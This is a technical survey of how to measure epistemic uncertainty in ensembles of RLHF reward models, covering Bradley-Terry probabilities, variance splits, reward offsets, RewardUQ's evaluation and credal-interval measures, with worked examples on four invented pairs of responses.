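# Measuring epistemic uncertainty in ensembles of preference and reward models

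## Preference probabilities and small ensembles

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people like more. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the AI system being trained (the policy) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to favor responses that score well. The outcome of training therefore depends heavily on whether the scores are accurate, but a single score doesn't indicate how much data supports it.

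A common remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how far apart their predictions are. Separately trained models should make similar predictions where the training data settle the answer, but they can differ where the data are thin. Reducing that disagreement to one number is difficult because there are several reasonable ways to do it, and they can rank the same cases differently.

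### From comparisons to probabilities

Reward models are trained mostly on comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving an absolute score, and the answers were just as useful for learning. With language models, the comparison is between two responses to the same prompt.

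To get from rewards to predictions about people, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the reward of one response and r(y′) for the reward of the other. The Bradley-Terry model gives the preference probability, the chance p that a person prefers y to y′, as

p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives p = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98, so the same increase in the gap raises p less as p nears 1. Swapping the two responses turns p into 1 − p. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

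Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as likely as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons in the dataset. Each label marks one response as preferred, but similar pairs receive conflicting labels. The loss on those pairs is lowest when the predicted probability matches the proportion of labels favoring each response, so the network learns intermediate probabilities.

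The formula is a simplification, and its assumptions often fail in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in reward matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who is judging. Because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is, Christiano and colleagues had already added a 10% chance that the person responds at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

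The formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, which causes trouble for ensembles. Adding the same constant c to every reward a model gives leaves the gap unchanged, since (r(y) + c) − (r(y′) + c) = r(y) − r(y′). The predictions stay the same too, so no amount of comparison data can determine c. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction.

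Suppose one model gives two responses the rewards 3 and 2, while another gives them −4 and −5. Both predict the same probability that people prefer the first response, p = 0.73, but their rewards for each response differ by seven points, so comparing raw rewards would wrongly suggest strong disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls both models' rewards toward zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for choosing which comparisons to label, uses a similar penalty for the same reason. Preference probabilities don't need this penalty because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards, which stays the same when a constant is added to both.

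### Where the members come from

Each of the M models in an ensemble is called a member. An ensemble is informative only if its members differ on inputs where the training data don't determine the prediction. The simplest way to build one is to repeat the same training with different random seeds. For language models this produces limited variety, because the members usually start from the same pretrained model and the seed affects only the initial weights of the new final layer and the fine-tuning. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles this way and suspected that the members were too similar to be of much use.

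Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion by pretraining five copies of T5, a Google text model, from scratch with different seeds. They fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but they disagreed on responses from a policy trained against one of them. Models with different pretraining disagreed more than those that shared it. Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining, however.

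Resampling the data takes less compute. Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors, each on a random sample of the comparisons drawn with replacement, so each sample left out roughly a third of them. For each ensemble member, Gleave and Irving either counted each comparison twice or left it out, with equal probability. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) assigned each training example to one randomly chosen member.

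The members can also share most of their parameters. In a multi-head ensemble, one large network turns the text into a vector of numbers, and each member is a small "head" that converts the vector into a reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, froze the large network and trained 20 heads on top of it, each with two layers of 128 units. Because every head works from the same vector, none can use information the vector omits. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), members share less than in a multi-head ensemble but more than fully separate models do. Each member has its own adapter, a set of small trainable matrices that modifies the inner layers of the shared network. *RewardUQ* used eight adapters. Random starting values may not make the adapters differ enough. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse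 Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that their LoRA members gave poor uncertainty estimates, which they attributed to a lack of variety. They added a term to the training loss that encourages the adapters to differ.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the parameter counts of three kinds of ensemble. If the large network has B parameters, each head has L and each adapter has A, then M separate models need M(B + L) parameters, M heads on one network need B + ML, and M adapters with their heads need B + M(L + A). Because B is in the billions, only the first total grows substantially with M. Three separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter model used in the paper have 21 billion parameters, all of which must fit in memory alongside the policy. Zhang and colleagues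 could not run that version in PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, so they tested it only by generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest reward.

Ensembles are usually small, with M between two and ten. Christiano and colleagues used three members, as did Zhang and colleagues, and Eisenstein and colleagues used five. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses only ten, even though its members are small networks with two layers of 64 units. Larger ensembles, such as the 20 heads in *RewardUQ* or the 42 members that Gleave and Irving tried, are exceptions. In an ensemble of five, each member supplies a fifth of the evidence, so how a measure treats a single outlying prediction matters a good deal.

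### Two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble of ten members can give the same average prediction for two pairs of responses even though its members agree on one pair and disagree on the other. For example, if all ten predict 0.5 on the first pair, while five predict 0.1 and five predict 0.9 on the second, the average is 0.5 both times.

Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric because studying the coin further won't help anyone predict whether it will land heads or tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic because they could look the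 word up in a dictionary.

When all ten members predict 0.5, this suggests that people split evenly on such pairs and that the data show it. More labels would then only confirm the split. This interpretation assumes that the members haven't all made the same mistake, which agreement alone cannot rule out. When five members predict 0.1 and five predict 0.9, at least half must be badly wrong about how people choose, and more labels on similar pairs should bring their predictions closer together.

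Averaging throws this distinction away. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same thing with coins: a coin known for certain to be fair and a coin about which nothing at all is known both get a probability of one half for heads. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, does not help if one applies it to the average. For a preference probability p the entropy in bits is

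H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a binary prediction reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 when the outcome is certain. It is 0.88 bits at 0.7 and 0.47 bits at 0.9 or 0.1. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases above. Entropy measures how predictable the next label is, not how well founded the prediction is, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard it as closer to a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

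Gleave and Irving concluded that the aleatoric part of the uncertainty in comparisons between summaries varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic part. Total uncertainty therefore could not stand in for epistemic uncertainty, as it might have if the aleatoric part were about the same for every pair.

### When annotators really differ

Much of the aleatoric uncertainty in preference data comes from people rather than chance. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates lapses of attention and unclear instructions, which it treats as noise, from disagreement that arises because annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) identifies ambiguity in the text itself as another source. Standard reward model training does not separate these sources and, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) observes,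 implicitly treats differing answers as noisy estimates of one true preference.

Whether disagreement counts as aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty depends less on its cause than on whether more data of the same kind would remove it. If half of the annotators want brief answers and half want thorough ones, then p = 0.5 is correct for many pairs, and more labels from the same people will not change that. Some datasets include several labels per comparison, which makes such splits visible. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on four of these datasets and uses the observed share of votes as the target instead of a single winner.

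This assumes that p describes a population. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, note that p can be read descriptively, as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response, but argue that it should instead represent one decision maker's subjective probability of preferring it. From here on, p has the population meaning, which fits how the data arise.

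The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two overlapping classes that become separable once the learner sees an additional feature. Aleatoric uncertainty then falls, but epistemic uncertainty rises because the richer model needs more data. Annotator identity would be such a feature. A reward model with access to it could predict who wants brevity, but would have to learn each person's tastes.

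Ensemble members should draw their data from one common pool of annotators. Suppose one member learns only from annotators who like brevity and another only from those who like detail. They may predict 0.1 and 0.9 for the same pair, and both may be right about their own annotators. More data from each group would reinforce the disagreement. The spread between these members mixes epistemic uncertainty with real differences between people, and no formula applied to their predictions can separate the two.

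The usual theory assumes that the reward function itself is not random. *RewardUQ* explains that under the Bradley-Terry model, all of the aleatoric uncertainty comes from the randomness of the label, so disagreement about rewards counts as epistemic. Yan and colleagues drop that assumption. They treat the reward as random and have each head output its mean and standard deviation. The added noise makes the predicted probability less sensitive to the reward gap, which pushes predictions toward 0.5.

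### Two ways to read five predictions

Even when the ensemble members are well built, their five predicted probabilities need interpretation. They can be interpreted as samples from a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the unknown preference probability p. The true p is fixed, and the distribution expresses how plausible each candidate value is. The spread of the predictions then reflects epistemic uncertainty, and where they cluster also matters.

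Alternatively, the predictions can mark the limits of a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions considered possible. With two outcomes, this is an interval [a, b], where a is the lowest prediction and b the highest. Every value in the interval counts as possible, including values that no member predicted, and none counts as more plausible than another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think sets express ignorance better than probability distributions do. A larger set represents less knowledge, and a new candidate can be added without making the others less plausible. In a distribution, giving probability to a new candidate leaves less for the others, because the total must be 1.

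A second-order distribution and a credal set respond differently when a sixth member joins an ensemble of five. If the new prediction falls in the middle of the other five, the second-order distribution looks more concentrated, but the credal set doesn't change. If it falls outside their range, the credal set grows, and adding more members can't shrink it.

Neither treating five ensemble members as samples from a distribution over reward models nor treating their lowest and highest predictions as bounds on the true preference probability is strictly justified. Training runs with different seeds are not true draws from such a distribution, and five draws would only roughly approximate it anyway. The true probability may also fall outside the range of the five predictions, and a single badly trained member can determine either end of that range.

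Four invented pairs of responses, each with predictions from five members, will serve as test cases.

| Pair | Members' preference probabilities | Mean | Entropy of the mean (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.811 |
| D | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.995 |

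Pair A is close to the case of the ten members that all predicted 0.5, so its uncertainty is almost entirely aleatoric. Pair B has the same mean, but its members' predictions range from a clear preference for one response to an equally clear preference for the other. Pair C is Pair B with every prediction raised by 0.25. All five members now favor the same response and disagree only about whether the preference is slight or overwhelming. Pair D has the same extremes as Pair B but no predictions near the middle, with three members on one side and two on the other.

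Pair A surely has the least epistemic uncertainty. The order of the other three pairs is much less obvious and depends on the measure.

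## Variance of member rewards and of member probabilities

Variance is the most widely used measure for reward model ensembles. The variance of the members' probabilities is highest for Pair D, equal for B and C, and close to zero for A. Variance is appealing partly because the variance of a label splits exactly into aleatoric and epistemic parts. However, researchers compute variance on three different quantities (the reward of one response, the reward gap and the preference probability), and the choice can reverse the ranking of the same cases.

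### Splitting the variance of a label

Let Y equal 1 if a person prefers the first response and 0 if they prefer the second. For a known probability p that a person prefers the first response, the variance of Y is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when people are evenly split and 0 when everyone agrees.

An ensemble supplies M candidates for p instead of one known value. Treat them as equally plausible, and write E[·] for the average over members, p̄ for the average prediction E[p], and Var(p) for E[p²] − p̄². Then

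E[p(1 − p)] = p̄ − E[p²] = p̄ − p̄² − Var(p),

and moving Var(p) to the other side gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The left side is the variance of the label under the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty. E[p(1 − p)] is the label variance that would remain, on average, if we knew which member was right, so it is the aleatoric part. Var(p) is the epistemic part.

| Pair | Total, p̄(1 − p̄) | Aleatoric, E[p(1 − p)] | Epistemic, Var(p) |
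|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2500 | 0.2498 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.2500 | 0.2300 | 0.0200 |
| C | 0.1875 | 0.1675 | 0.0200 |
| D | 0.2484 | 0.2100 | 0.0384 |

Total uncertainty is nearly the same for A, B and D, while Var(p) differs between A and D by a factor of almost 200. Even for D, the epistemic part is only about 15% of the total, because a single yes-or-no label is so noisy that fairly serious disagreement between members adds little to its variance.

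D has a much higher variance than B, although both range from 0.3 to 0.7. Variance is half the average squared difference between two members drawn at random (with replacement), so it depends on every pair of members. Five members form ten pairs, and only one pair in B differs by the full 0.4, compared with six in D. B and C have the same variance because adding 0.25 to every prediction doesn't change the differences between them. Some researchers have made this property an axiom for measures of epistemic uncertainty.

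Var(p) also has an upper bound of p̄(1 − p̄), because the aleatoric part can't be negative. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 only when half the members predict 0 and the other half predict 1. If the members average 0.95, Var(p) can't exceed 0.0475, however they disagree.

All these figures use the sum of squared deviations divided by M, as the exact split requires. Many papers divide by M − 1 instead, because dividing by M underestimates the variance when the members are treated as a sample from a larger population of possible training runs. For five members, dividing by M − 1 raises every value by a quarter and doesn't change any ranking. The choice of divisor does matter when comparing ensembles of different sizes.

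A bigger worry is that a variance estimated from only a few members is noisy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from M members as √(2/(M − 1)), which is about 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. The formula assumes normally distributed values, so it is only a rough guide for probabilities. D's variance is less than twice B's, and a difference of that size could easily be due to which five training runs happened to be in the ensemble.

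### What the variance means, and the label-wise version

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) derives the same split from the squared error of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster chooses a single probability q and incurs a loss of (q − Y)². If the ensemble's candidates are equally plausible, the expected loss is smallest at q = p̄, where it equals p̄(1 − p̄). A forecaster who knew the true p would choose q = p and have an expected loss of p(1 − p), which averages E[p(1 − p)] over the candidates. The difference between these two expected losses is Var(p), the expected reduction in loss from learning the true preference probability.

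For Pair D, the best forecast without further knowledge is 0.46, with an expected squared penalty of 0.2484. Learning whether the true probability is 0.3 or 0.7 would reduce the expected penalty to 0.21 in either case. The same argument with a logarithmic penalty yields mutual information, so the variance of member probabilities and mutual information differ mainly in how they penalize errors.

Sale and colleagues extend the variance measure to problems with more than two outcomes, where variance has no direct meaning because the outcomes are categories such as "melanoma" or "lymphoma". They treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question, compute the variance of its predicted probability, and add up the results. In one of their demonstrations, which uses scans of cancer patients, the ensemble had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma for one image but a lot about lung cancer and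 lymphoma. A doctor could then label more examples of only those two diseases.

A comparison between two responses has just two labels, "first preferred" and "second preferred", with probabilities p and 1 − p. These have the same variance, since one rises exactly as the other falls. The label-wise epistemic uncertainty is therefore

Var(p) + Var(1 − p) = 2·Var(p),

which is 0.0004 for A, 0.04 for B and C, and 0.0768 for D. An earlier paper, *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023), lets each label have its own weight, for cases where some mistakes cost more than others. With two labels the weights w₁ and w₂ only multiply Var(p) by w₁ + w₂. So the label-wise approach adds nothing for preference data except a constant factor, which is worth checking for when comparing numbers across papers.

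### The offset problem

All of the above applies to preference probabilities. Much of the work on reward models instead measures the spread of the rewards themselves, before they are converted to probabilities. A practical reason is that a policy produces one response at a time during training, so methods that lower uncertain rewards usually need an uncertainty for that response alone.

Comparison data never determine the additive constant in each member's rewards. Five members could agree exactly that y is one point better than y′ and still have rewards with offsets of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

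| Offset | Reward of y | Reward of y′ | Reward gap | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| **Standard deviation** | **1.58** | **1.58** | **0** | **0** |

The reward of each response looks very uncertain, even though nothing in this ensemble suggests doubt about what people prefer. (The standard deviations here use a divisor of M − 1, as in most reward model papers.)

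The mistake gets worse when someone turns separate reward uncertainties into bounds on a probability. *RewardUQ* takes the members' mean reward r(y) and standard deviation u(y), and sets a range of r(y) ± β·u(y) for each response, where β controls how wide the range is. The highest plausible preference probability pairs the top of the range for y with the bottom of the range for y′, and the lowest does the reverse:

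p_high = σ([r(y) + β·u(y)] − [r(y′) − β·u(y′)])

p_low = σ([r(y) − β·u(y)] − [r(y′) + β·u(y′)])

In the example, the average reward gap is 1 and each reward has a standard deviation of 1.58. At β = 1, the gap ranges from 1 − 3.16 to 1 + 3.16, so the bounds on the preference probability are about 0.10 and 0.98. At β = 2, which *RewardUQ* uses for its ensemble of heads, the bounds are 0.005 and 0.999, even though all five members predict 0.73.

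These bounds can be too wide even without offsets, because they assume that one reward could be at its highest while the other is at its lowest. If a member's errors on the two responses are independent and both have standard deviation u, the gap has a standard deviation of only 1.41u, but the bounds allow for 2u. The excess is larger when the errors tend to go in the same direction, and offsets are the extreme case of this.

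Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) shows how much this matters in practice. They trained ten reward heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and ran them on RewardBench, a public test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. Rewards were on a scale from 1 to 20. For each prompt, they computed the variance across heads of the better response's reward and of the gap between the two responses' rewards.

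| RewardBench category | Median variance of one response's reward | Median variance of the reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

Chat has the smallest spread across heads in the rewards for single responses, but the largest spread in the reward gap between two responses. On Reasoning, the heads' rewards for any given response spread by about two points, but the gap between the two responses is nearly the same for every head.

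The variance of the gap between two rewards equals the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the errors on the two responses were unrelated, it would be about double the variance of one reward, but here it is far smaller. Banerjee and colleagues don't report the variance for the worse responses, but if it is similar, their averages imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 on Chat and 0.99 on Reasoning between a head's deviations on the two responses. Each head multiplies the network's representation of the text by a set of weights and adds no constant term, so the shared deviation must come from what the two representations have in common, which presumably includes the prompt.

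However, not all of the disagreement is offset. A variance of 1.38 on Chat means the gaps typically differ by more than a point, enough to change a preference probability noticeably. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads differ in their implied preferences as well as their scores.

Measuring spread on reward gaps or preference probabilities avoids the problem of arbitrary offsets between members. If a method needs the reward of a single response, the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add in training keeps the offsets small. Without that penalty, the minimum and median rewards across members are meaningless, as is the variance. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary contradicts its source, don't have this problem, because the labels fix the offset.

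*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses when scorers disagree, instead rescales each scorer's rewards for each prompt by subtracting the scorer's average over all the candidates and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in both offset and scale. That may be acceptable with many candidates, but with only two candidates and one score each, every scorer's normalized rewards are +0.71 and −0.71 (unless it scores them equally), so the size of the original difference is lost.

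### From reward gaps to probabilities

Gaps and probabilities are both free of offsets, but they aren't interchangeable. The function σ, which turns a gap into a probability, has the slope

σ′(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = p(1 − p).

For a small spread, a change in the gap therefore changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, and

SD(p) ≈ p(1 − p) · SD(gap),

where SD stands for standard deviation. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.10 at a gap of 2 and below 0.02 at a gap of 4. In other words the probability saturates. A gap of 0 ± 1 spans probabilities from 0.27 to 0.73, while a gap of 4 ± 1 spans only 0.95 to 0.99. The members are equally unsure of the gap in both cases.

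The approximation fails when the members' reward gaps vary widely. For five members with gaps of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, it gives a standard deviation of 0.71 for the probabilities, but the standard deviation of a set of probabilities cannot exceed 0.5. The actual value is 0.39.

Saturation changes the ranking of the four test pairs. Inverting the formula gives the gap behind each prediction p, which is log(p/(1 − p)) with the natural logarithm. The variance of the gaps, again dividing by M, is 0.003 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.92 for C and 0.69 for D. C now ranks first, although it tied with B and trailed D on the variance of probabilities. C's members all favor the same response, but a prediction of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of 0.2 and a prediction of 0.95 to a gap of 2.9.

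That one prediction of 0.95 contributes more than half of C's gap variance. Raising it to 0.99 would increase the gap variance from 0.92 to 2.43, but the variance of the probabilities only from 0.020 to 0.023. Gap variance is very sensitive to how extreme a confident member's prediction is, and comparison data constrain this poorly. Distinguishing 0.95 from 0.99 takes many labels because nearly all of them go the same way in both cases.

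In *S-EPOA*, a paper on learning from comparisons of robot movements, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of the saturation effect. They assume that each member's estimate of a reward is the true value plus normally distributed noise, with the same variance for every reward. Even though the noise is equal for all rewards, the variance of the members' preference probabilities approximately increases as the gap between the two options' true rewards shrinks. Mu and colleagues consider this a defect because using the variance to choose comparisons for labeling tends to select the ones that people find hardest to judge.

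Whether this is a defect depends on how the variance of member probabilities is used. If the aim is to predict which response people prefer, it makes sense to ignore doubt about whether a reward gap is 3 or 5, because the answer is nearly certain either way. But a policy in training receives the reward itself, so a two-point difference matters as much at the top of the scale as in the middle.

The variance of the members' probabilities can also be a poor predictor of error. Gleave and Irving used this variance, Var(p), in their experiments on summaries. To check it against a known truth, they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as correct. They then drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained an ensemble on part of the data, and compared the ensemble's variance on each pair with the error of its prediction. The rank correlation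 was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that variance and error ranked the pairs identically. It rose modestly with more members and larger models.

### RewardUQ and the choice of model

*RewardUQ* measures spread on single rewards, with the bounds given above. It compares four ways of getting a mean reward r and an uncertainty u:

- Twenty small heads on a frozen language model, with u as the standard deviation of their rewards.
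- Eight LoRA adapters, again with the standard deviation.
- One model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a policy directly from comparisons, so that the reward is implicit in how much more likely the policy makes a response than the original model did. Switching off random parts of the final representation (dropout) twenty times gives twenty rewards, and u is their standard deviation.
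- One linear head with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights. It has no members at all, and u comes from a formula.

The training loss for the heads and adapters includes the penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues. *RewardUQ* calls this penalty a crucial step that people often overlook, but for the ensemble of heads, its search over settings chose a penalty of zero for three of the ten base models. Offsets were probably small in those cases even without the penalty, because large ones would have widened the ranges and worsened the score that guided the search.

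The linear head has a version of the same problem. Its uncertainty formula uses the differences between the representations of preferred and rejected responses. Subtraction cancels whatever the two representations have in common, so the comparisons can't reduce uncertainty in that direction, and each individual reward remains uncertain because of it.

To score the models, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident when the reward ranges of the two responses don't overlap, which is the same as saying that the bounds on the preference probability exclude 0.5. Let W be the share of comparisons where the model favors the response that people preferred, CT the share where it is confident and right, and CF the share where it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

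RS = CT / (W + α(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + αW).

At α = 0, the score is the fraction of right predictions that are confident minus the fraction of wrong predictions that are confident, so accuracy does not directly affect it. At α = 1, it is CT − CF. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise between the two.

Under this compromise, a model can raise its score by discarding its uncertainty altogether, at least if nothing else is checked. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time, and confident on half of its right predictions and a quarter of its wrong ones, scores 0.34. If all its ranges shrink to zero width, so that it is confident about every prediction, it scores 0.40.

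*RewardUQ* also checks calibration. The expected calibration error groups predictions of similar size and averages the difference between the predicted probability and the share of people's choices that went that way. The expected bound calibration error does the same for the bounds but counts only violations, such as an upper bound of 0.7 where the actual share is 0.75. *RewardUQ* considered only settings with errors below 0.05 and 0.01 respectively, then ranked those by score. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would give a bound error of zero, so ranges that offsets have made too wide can be detected only through the ranking score, which never counts overlapping ranges as confident.

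The experiments started from two families of Qwen 3 models. The first was general-purpose and ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The second ranged up to 8 billion parameters, and the company Skywork had already fine-tuned its models as reward models on some 26 million comparisons. *RewardUQ* trained on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench. It ran the adapters and the dropout model only up to 4 billion parameters because they required more compute.

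The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads on one of the three datasets. The starting model and its size made more difference than the method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from the Skywork models than from general-purpose ones. With general-purpose models, they fell behind the adapters and the dropout model, which can adjust the representation. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

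The methods differed even less in calibration. The calibration error mostly stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The clearest exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, where the bound error rose sharply.

*RewardUQ* recommends building an ensemble from a model that has already learned to predict preferences, which most earlier work didn't do. It doesn't recommend a way to summarize the members' outputs. Its appendix gives both the variance split and the corresponding split for entropy, but its experiments use neither. The experiments vary the model but always measure its uncertainty as the standard deviation of individual rewards, so they never apply two measures to the same ensemble.

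## Width of the interval between the lowest and highest member

The width of the interval is the highest preference probability from any member minus the lowest. It is 0.04 for Pair A and 0.4 for B, C and D, so B and D tie even though D has almost twice B's variance. Width is a suitable measure if the predictions are taken to mark the limits of a credal set.

### From five predictions to one interval

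Let a be the lowest of the members' preference probabilities and b the highest. The smallest credal set that contains all the predictions is their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. With two outcomes, these averages make up the interval [a, b]. Swapping the two responses changes the interval to [1 − b, 1 − a], which has the same width.

Offsets don't affect the width, because it uses preference probabilities. Since σ is increasing, the lowest and highest members are the same whether we compare reward gaps or probabilities. The width differs between the two scales because probabilities saturate near 1. On the scale of reward gaps, C's interval is 2.7 wide, while B's and D's are each 1.7.

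Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a coin to show how the width of a credal set should behave. After n tosses with h heads, a standard method known as the imprecise Dirichlet model gives the interval

[h/(n + 2), (h + 2)/(n + 2)]

for the probability of heads. Its width is 2/(n + 2), which is 1 before the first toss, 0.17 after ten and 0.02 after a hundred. The share of heads moves the interval but doesn't change its width, so the width depends only on the amount of evidence.

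An ensemble's width has no such fixed relation to the amount of data, because it also depends on how much the training runs differ.

### The generalized Hartley measure

Width also has a basis in information theory. In 1928 the engineer Ralph Hartley proposed measuring uncertainty by counting possibilities. If the truth could be any of N alternatives, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, which is 0 for one alternative and 1 for two. The Hartley measure doesn't use probabilities, so it describes pure ignorance, while Shannon entropy describes pure randomness.

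A credal set combines the two, and Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral extended Hartley's measure to it in 2000. Their generalized Hartley measure is

GH = Σ m(S) · log₂ |S|,

where the sum runs over every nonempty group S of outcomes and |S| is the number of outcomes in the group. The weight m(S) comes from lower probabilities. The lower probability of a group is the smallest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and m(S) is what remains of it after subtracting the weights of all smaller groups inside S.

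With two outcomes there are only three groups:

- "First preferred" has lower probability a, so its weight is a.
- "Second preferred" has lower probability 1 − b, so its weight is 1 − b.
- Both outcomes together have probability 1, so their weight is 1 − a − (1 − b) = b − a.

A group of one contributes nothing to the sum because log₂ 1 = 0, and the group of two has a factor of log₂ 2 = 1, so the sum is b − a, the interval width. For Pair C, every distribution in the credal set assigns a probability of at least 0.55 to the first response and at least 0.05 to the second. The width is the remaining 0.40, which could go to either response.

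### Total, aleatoric and epistemic parts

Suppose someone has to guess which of two responses a person will prefer. Guessing the first is wrong with probability 1 − p, which is at most 1 − a for any p in the interval. Guessing the second is wrong with probability p, which is at most b. The safer guess therefore has a worst-case error rate of min(1 − a, b). Hüllermeier and colleagues use this quantity as the total uncertainty and split it as

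min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a).

The last term, the width, is the epistemic part, and min(a, 1 − b) is the aleatoric part. For a known p, the best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), and min(a, 1 − b) is the lowest value of this error rate in the interval.

| Pair | Interval | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.48, 0.52] | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| B | [0.30, 0.70] | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
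| C | [0.55, 0.95] | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| D | [0.30, 0.70] | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

B and C differ in their total. The total is below 0.5 whenever the whole interval lies on one side of 1/2, as it does for C, because one guess is then right more often than not for every p in the interval. For B, either guess could be wrong up to 70% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, since a coin toss is wrong half the time whatever people prefer.

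Hüllermeier and colleagues derived the formula from odds. The smallest odds in favor of the first response are a/(1 − a), and the smallest in favor of the second are (1 − b)/b. An earlier method for choosing which examples to label used the larger of these, u, as a measure of certainty. Because u has no upper limit, they converted it to 1/(1 + u), which equals min(1 − a, b). They also proved that this is the only total that meets six conditions they set.

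The epistemic part of Pair C's uncertainty is 89% of the total under the interval split but only 11% under the variance split. This is partly because the variance split averages the aleatoric part over all five members, while the interval split takes the lowest value, which for C comes from the member that predicts 0.95. The variance split also squares differences between probabilities, which shrinks them. A statement such as "most of this uncertainty is epistemic" therefore means little without the name of the measure.

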